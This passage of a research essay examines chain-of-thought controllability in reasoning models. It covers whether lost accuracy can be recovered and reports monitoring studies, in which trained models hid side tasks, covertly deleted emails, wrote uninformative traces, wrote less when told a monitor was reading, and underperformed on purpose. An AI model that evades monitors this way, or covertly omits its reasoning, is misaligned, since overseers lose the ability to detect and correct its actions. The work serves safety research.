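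Recovering the lost performance could also undo the control. In one experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy studied Qwen3-32B models trained on Claude's responses to view questions through a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make them less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. The training lowered their GPQA scores. Further training on Qwen's own answers to general prompts restored the scores but weakened the new behaviour, by as much as 88% at the worst point in a single run. Mixing in Qwen's answers from the start recovered most of the lost GPQA performance and kept the behaviour. Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not improve GPQA scores, so the benefit came from Qwen's own way of writing and not from the prompts.

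*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* (2026) found that when training instead removes a behaviour, brief retraining on the model's own earlier outputs often restored capability without bringing much of the behaviour back. Training adds reasoning control, so the experiments with Claude's responses are the closer parallel. Reasoning control is also a new skill for most models, like Sheikh's multiplication in base 7, which later training erased.

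A direct test could start from the Qwen3-32B model that imitated GPT-5, because both its loss and its gain in compliance were large:

1. Before the controllability training, save the original model's responses to a few thousand general prompts. These prompts should contain no reasoning instructions, because the original model disobeys most of them and its responses would teach disobedience.
2. Train the model on GPT-5's responses, then measure its accuracy with and without reasoning instructions, and its compliance on both trained and unseen instructions.
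3. Continue training on the saved responses and repeat the measurements after 5, 10, 20 and 50 updates.
4. Give the original model the same extra training, in case this raises accuracy by itself. In another run, replace the saved responses with GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. In a third, mix the saved responses into the training from the start.

Let $A$ be accuracy without an instruction and $C$ the compliance rate. After $k$ updates, the share of the lost accuracy that has returned and the share of the gained compliance that remains are

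$$R_k=\frac{A_k-A_{\text{trained}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{trained}}}, \qquad S_k=\frac{C_k-C_{\text{original}}}{C_{\text{trained}}-C_{\text{original}}}.$$

Training on GPT-5's responses lowered accuracy from 61% to 43% and raised compliance on ReasonIF from 13% to 92%. If the recovered model scored 58% and complied 85% of the time, $R_k$ would be 15/18, or 0.83, and $S_k$ would be 72/79, or 0.91. Most of the lost accuracy would then have been due to suppressed ability, which the developer could restore without giving up control. With 400 problems and one answer to each, sampling error would make $R_k$ uncertain by roughly a quarter in either direction, so the test would need repeated answers and several training runs.

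If accuracy returned but compliance disappeared, the ability would have survived, but this recovery method would be useless to a developer who wants control. The run that mixed in the saved responses from the start would then show whether training in a different order could keep both. If accuracy stayed low even after the longest recovery training, lost ability would be the more likely explanation, though Sheikh's experience with "Wait" is a reason to try more than one remedy before concluding this. Accuracy with the instruction present matters in every case. If it stayed low after ordinary accuracy had recovered, the remaining loss would be a compliance cost, which the inherent view predicts.

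## Does controllable reasoning help or harm oversight?

Even if a developer could recover the lost accuracy while keeping the reasoning controllable, controllability might not improve oversight, or might weaken it. Researchers disagree about which is more likely.

Controllable reasoning can help overseers. A trace with labelled steps in a fixed order, in a language the reviewer knows, is easier to read, and a program can check that no required step is missing. Yakovleva and colleagues aim mainly for compliance with a requested procedure and treat better answers as a by-product. Control can also protect users, as when Puerto's models learned to keep private details out of their traces.

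Puerto's result also shows a danger, because a model that can leave a password out of its reasoning trace may be able to leave out a plan to cheat. OpenAI calls low controllability "a feature, not a bug" and treats any rise in it as an early warning. If OpenAI is right, developers who give up accuracy to make traces more controllable also make oversight worse.

### CoT-Control

OpenAI's view rests largely on the CoT-Control benchmark, which Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) present in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*. Each of its 13,000 or more tasks pairs a problem from one of five existing benchmarks with one instruction about the trace. The problems range from graduate-level science to repairing real software. Some instructions add something to the trace, such as a given word after every sentence, and some change its style, such as using only lower-case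 letters. Others suppress content, for example by requiring a model to work through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Suppressing content is closer to what misleading a monitor would require than anything in ReasonIF.

Frontier models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it in 2.7% of its traces but 61.9% of its answers. (The abstract of the conference paper gives the trace figure as 5%.) The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then continued to break it, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding the task.

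Larger models complied somewhat more often, although the effect tapered off at the largest sizes. Compliance fell when models reasoned longer, when problems were harder, and as reinforcement learning went on. This is reassuring if serious misbehaviour requires long reasoning about hard problems, because control was weakest under those conditions. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance by at most 4 percentage points. An automated search for better prompts also raised compliance, but the gains carried over poorly to new instructions.

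OpenAI's account of the benchmark gives compliance rates and no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether models answered worse when they obeyed.

The low scores may also understate what the models could do, since part of the failure comes from their habit of opening with words such as "Okay". When Van Deventer and colleagues banned those openings and put an example of reasoning that followed instructions in the prompt, average compliance reached 0.49 for Qwen3-32B and 0.37 for OLMo. This habit does little to protect monitoring, because a model can leave evidence out of the middle of its trace without changing its opening.

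### How little training it takes

Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh tested how easily fine-tuning could raise these scores. They trained two GPT-OSS models and two Qwen3 models on traces edited to follow the ReasonIF instructions, then measured compliance on CoT-Control. After only 240 examples, average compliance across the four models rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The two benchmarks share an instruction about capital letters, but leaving it out reduced the gain only from 5.9 points to 5.0.

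A compliance rate of 8.8% is still low. But Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh infer from the small size of the dataset that the examples probably brought out an ability the models already had. They think developers are unlikely to train for controllability on purpose but might increase it by accident. Controllability had already risen in OpenAI's models, from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI did not seem certain why.

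When the prompt included the reasoning instruction, the effect on accuracy was mixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh did not test whether the trained models had become harder to monitor and left that question for later work.

They also point out that both benchmarks test only instructed control, which is a model's ability to follow an instruction about its trace. A model could also shape its trace unasked, for instance because training has given it some reason to, and a prompt might never bring this out. Unprompted control matters more for oversight, since a misbehaving model will not usually have a user telling it what to hide. Instructed control is evidence of what a model could do, but finding out how often it would do so unprompted requires a separate test.

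### Monitorability before and after training

Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, ran both tests on the same model before and after training. They began with 15,000 math problems that GPT-OSS-20B had answered correctly and needed written reasoning to solve. GPT-5.5 rewrote each reasoning trace in the voice of a different persona and kept the final answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the rewritten traces, each paired with an instruction naming its persona. The examples contained no malicious personas and nothing about avoiding a monitor.

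The trained model complied with CoT-Control's instructions more often than the original model or the version from Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh. Its traces were shorter, which makes compliance easier, but it also complied more often on short and medium traces of the same length.

To measure monitorability, Yong and colleagues gave each model a main task, such as a mathematics problem, and a side task, such as a small programming task. The monitor, GPT-5.5, was given the main task and the trace but not the request for the side task, and had to classify whether the trace contained evidence of a side task. Without any instruction to hide the side task, the average g-mean² across the tests was 0.94 for the original model and 0.68 for the trained one. When the prompt told the trained model to hide the side task, its score fell to 0.22.

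These scores are easier to interpret as detection rates. Yong and colleagues set the monitor's threshold separately for each model so that it would wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary traces. If the true negative rate stayed near 0.95, the true positive rates were roughly

$$\frac{0.94}{0.95}\approx 0.99,\qquad \frac{0.68}{0.95}\approx 0.72,\qquad \frac{0.22}{0.95}\approx 0.23.$$

The monitor therefore missed about 1% of successful side tasks before training and 28% after it. When the model was instructed to hide them, the monitor missed 77%.

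The original model's score changed relatively little when it received the same instruction to hide. This is good evidence that controllability itself can harm monitoring, because the instruction only worked on the model that could follow it. The fall from 0.94 to 0.68 is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on GPT-5.5's rewritten traces may have changed what the model habitually mentions as well as teaching it to follow instructions. Shorter traces don't explain the whole fall, since the gap remained between traces of similar length.

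The damage was smaller when the side task was hard. On physics side tasks that the trained model could solve without written reasoning, its g-mean² was 0.16 below the original model's, compared with 0.07 below on those that required written reasoning. Side tasks drawn from competitive programming stayed highly monitorable even when the prompt asked the model to hide them. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* shows that monitoring can still fail on tasks that need only a modest amount of written reasoning.

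Yong and colleagues repeated the training on a much larger model, Kimi-K2.6, and tested it on multi-step tasks that used software tools. In one task, the trained model set up a covert rule to delete emails but discussed only the main task in its trace, while the original model discussed the deletion openly. The trained model had more chances to reveal what it was doing in longer runs, and its monitorability approached 1.0 in the longest runs when it wasn't instructed to hide.

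The same study also has the best evidence in favour of control. Yong and colleagues wrote prompts that told the model to set out its reasoning about any hidden task separately, or to state what had influenced its answer. Monitorability generally improved, and on two tests that used hints it rose to about the original model's level or higher. A developer could put such an instruction in every prompt, but it helps only while the model follows it, and in these experiments the model had no reason to disobey. The tests don't show what happens when a developer's instruction to disclose conflicts with a user's instruction to hide.

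### Adding to a trace and leaving things out

Distinguishing between kinds of control could reconcile the two sides. Auditors want models that can add labels to their reasoning and follow a format, while the worry is about models that can leave things out of it.

Van Deventer and colleagues found some support for this division in twelve models they had not trained further. Models that did well on one instruction to add or restyle text tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.61. Performance on two suppression instructions, avoiding a given word and avoiding the first person, was mostly unrelated or negatively related to performance on the add-or-restyle instructions, with an average correlation of −0.29.

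In a test where the monitor had to identify the physics theorems a model used, compliance with each of the six instructions to add or restyle text correlated positively with monitorability (0.29 to 0.74), while compliance with the suppression instructions correlated negatively (−0.55 and −0.37). With twelve models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 in either direction to be significant at the 95% level, so neither negative correlation is significant. Van Deventer and colleagues computed 48 such correlations, two or three of which would reach significance by chance. The pattern was weak or absent on several of their other tests, and they treat the results as descriptive.

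They also discuss work by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels that fits the division less well. After training on documents about monitoring, models that were better at following an instruction to start each sentence with a set marker tended to obscure their reasoning more, even though that instruction only adds text. Skill at changing letter case did not predict how much models obscured their reasoning.

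More seriously, training in one kind of control seems to carry over to the other. Yong and colleagues trained their model only to change its voice, yet it became much better at suppressing words. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh trained mostly on format, and word suppression was also among the largest gains they recorded. A developer who teaches a model to label its steps may therefore also teach it to omit some of them, even if the two skills look separate in models without such training.

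### GPT-6 Astra

Until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it could point out that deployed models had little control of either kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares traces of similar length, because longer traces are harder to control. The table gives compliance on CoT-Control's question-answering tasks for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Compliance rate (%) |
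|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large increase, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Astra, in its own evaluation.

Astra is also an exception to the pattern that reinforcement learning reduces controllability. Its controllability rose during that stage of training, and OpenAI is still investigating why. OpenAI is fairly confident that its graders put no significant direct pressure on the traces, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture were not responsible. It found that the rise coincided with a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning. AISI measured this ability as the time a person needs to solve mathematics problems that the model gets right half the time without a trace. That time was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes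 for Astra, though some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data.

The connection makes sense, because a model that does not need its trace to reach the answer can put anything in it. In an example that OpenAI published, the prompt asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra answered correctly, but its trace described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, which gave a monitor no information. If obeying an instruction barely reduces a model's performance, that can therefore be a bad sign for oversight, because the useful reasoning may never have been in the trace. It may also mean that the instruction left the useful reasoning alone.

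Astra is also less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that don't encourage it to hide anything. Most of the difference comes from Astra's shorter reasoning traces, some of which are empty or nearly empty, and the gap largely disappears when Astra reasons for longer. The gap remained even in long traces on two tests, one about destructive actions and one about patients' opinions in health questions. A monitor that read only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, but one that read everything generally did worse on Astra.

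In one of its evasion tests, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy computer system and measured how often a monitor that read only the reasoning trace noticed a successful attack. When the prompt did not mention monitoring, the monitor noticed every successful attack. When the prompt said that a monitor was reading the trace, without asking Astra to do anything about it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed a substantial share of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all. GPT-6 Sol, which is less controllable, showed no such change.

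Unprompted control did not appear in every test. When OpenAI asked the models to do deliberately badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, mentioning the monitor made little difference to how often it detected Astra doing so. An explicit instruction to avoid detection lowered Astra's detection rate to below 11%, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model could solve long mathematics problems as a side task without detection, which agrees with Yong's finding that hard side tasks are difficult to hide.

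OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. But a less monitorable model would also produce fewer flags, which makes the comparison less reassuring. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many serious actions are visible without the reasoning trace.

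Astra's extra control did not help the monitor either. On a set of programming tasks that models can pass only by cheating, prompting Astra to be less monitorable lowered the monitor's detection rate, but prompting it to be more monitorable did not raise the rate. Yong's more encouraging results with disclosure prompts may not hold for the most capable models.

### Measuring all three together

Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in far more than controllability, so comparing them cannot isolate its effects. Doing so requires measuring compliance, monitorability and accuracy in one model before and after training. Yong and colleagues come closest, but their training replaced whole traces with another model's rewriting, which can itself do damage. Yakovleva's edit-based training avoids most of that damage, so measuring its effect on monitorability would show whether a developer can gain control with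 little loss of performance and without weakening the monitor.

An experiment could compare the original Qwen3-32B with Yakovleva's versions, using five prompts for each task:

| Prompt | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No mention of the trace | Performance drift, and how much the model discloses by default |
| A harmless instruction about format | Compliance cost, and whether the format helps the monitor |
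| A request to disclose what influenced the answer | Whether control can improve monitorability |
| A statement that a monitor reads the trace | Unprompted control |
| A request to withhold something | Instructed control at its most harmful |

The tasks should include some that the model can do without written reasoning and some that it cannot, because Yong's results differed between the two. Researchers would also need to compare traces of similar length and report results for the suppression instructions separately. They could measure how much of any change comes from extra training alone by training another copy of the model for equally long on its own ordinary traces.

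The experiment would need plenty of misbehaviour to detect. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of it before training and 80% after. To have an 80% chance of finding that difference significant at the 95% level, each version of the model must supply about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.2)}{0.1^2}\approx 196$$

independent cases for each prompt. Hidden side tasks can provide them, since the experimenter decides how many to set.

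If detection fell only when the prompt included a request to withhold something, a developer could keep the control and screen prompts for such requests. Screening would not be enough if detection also fell when the prompt merely mentioned a monitor or did not mention the trace, because there would be no request to find. The training would then have made monitoring worse, even if it did not reduce accuracy.
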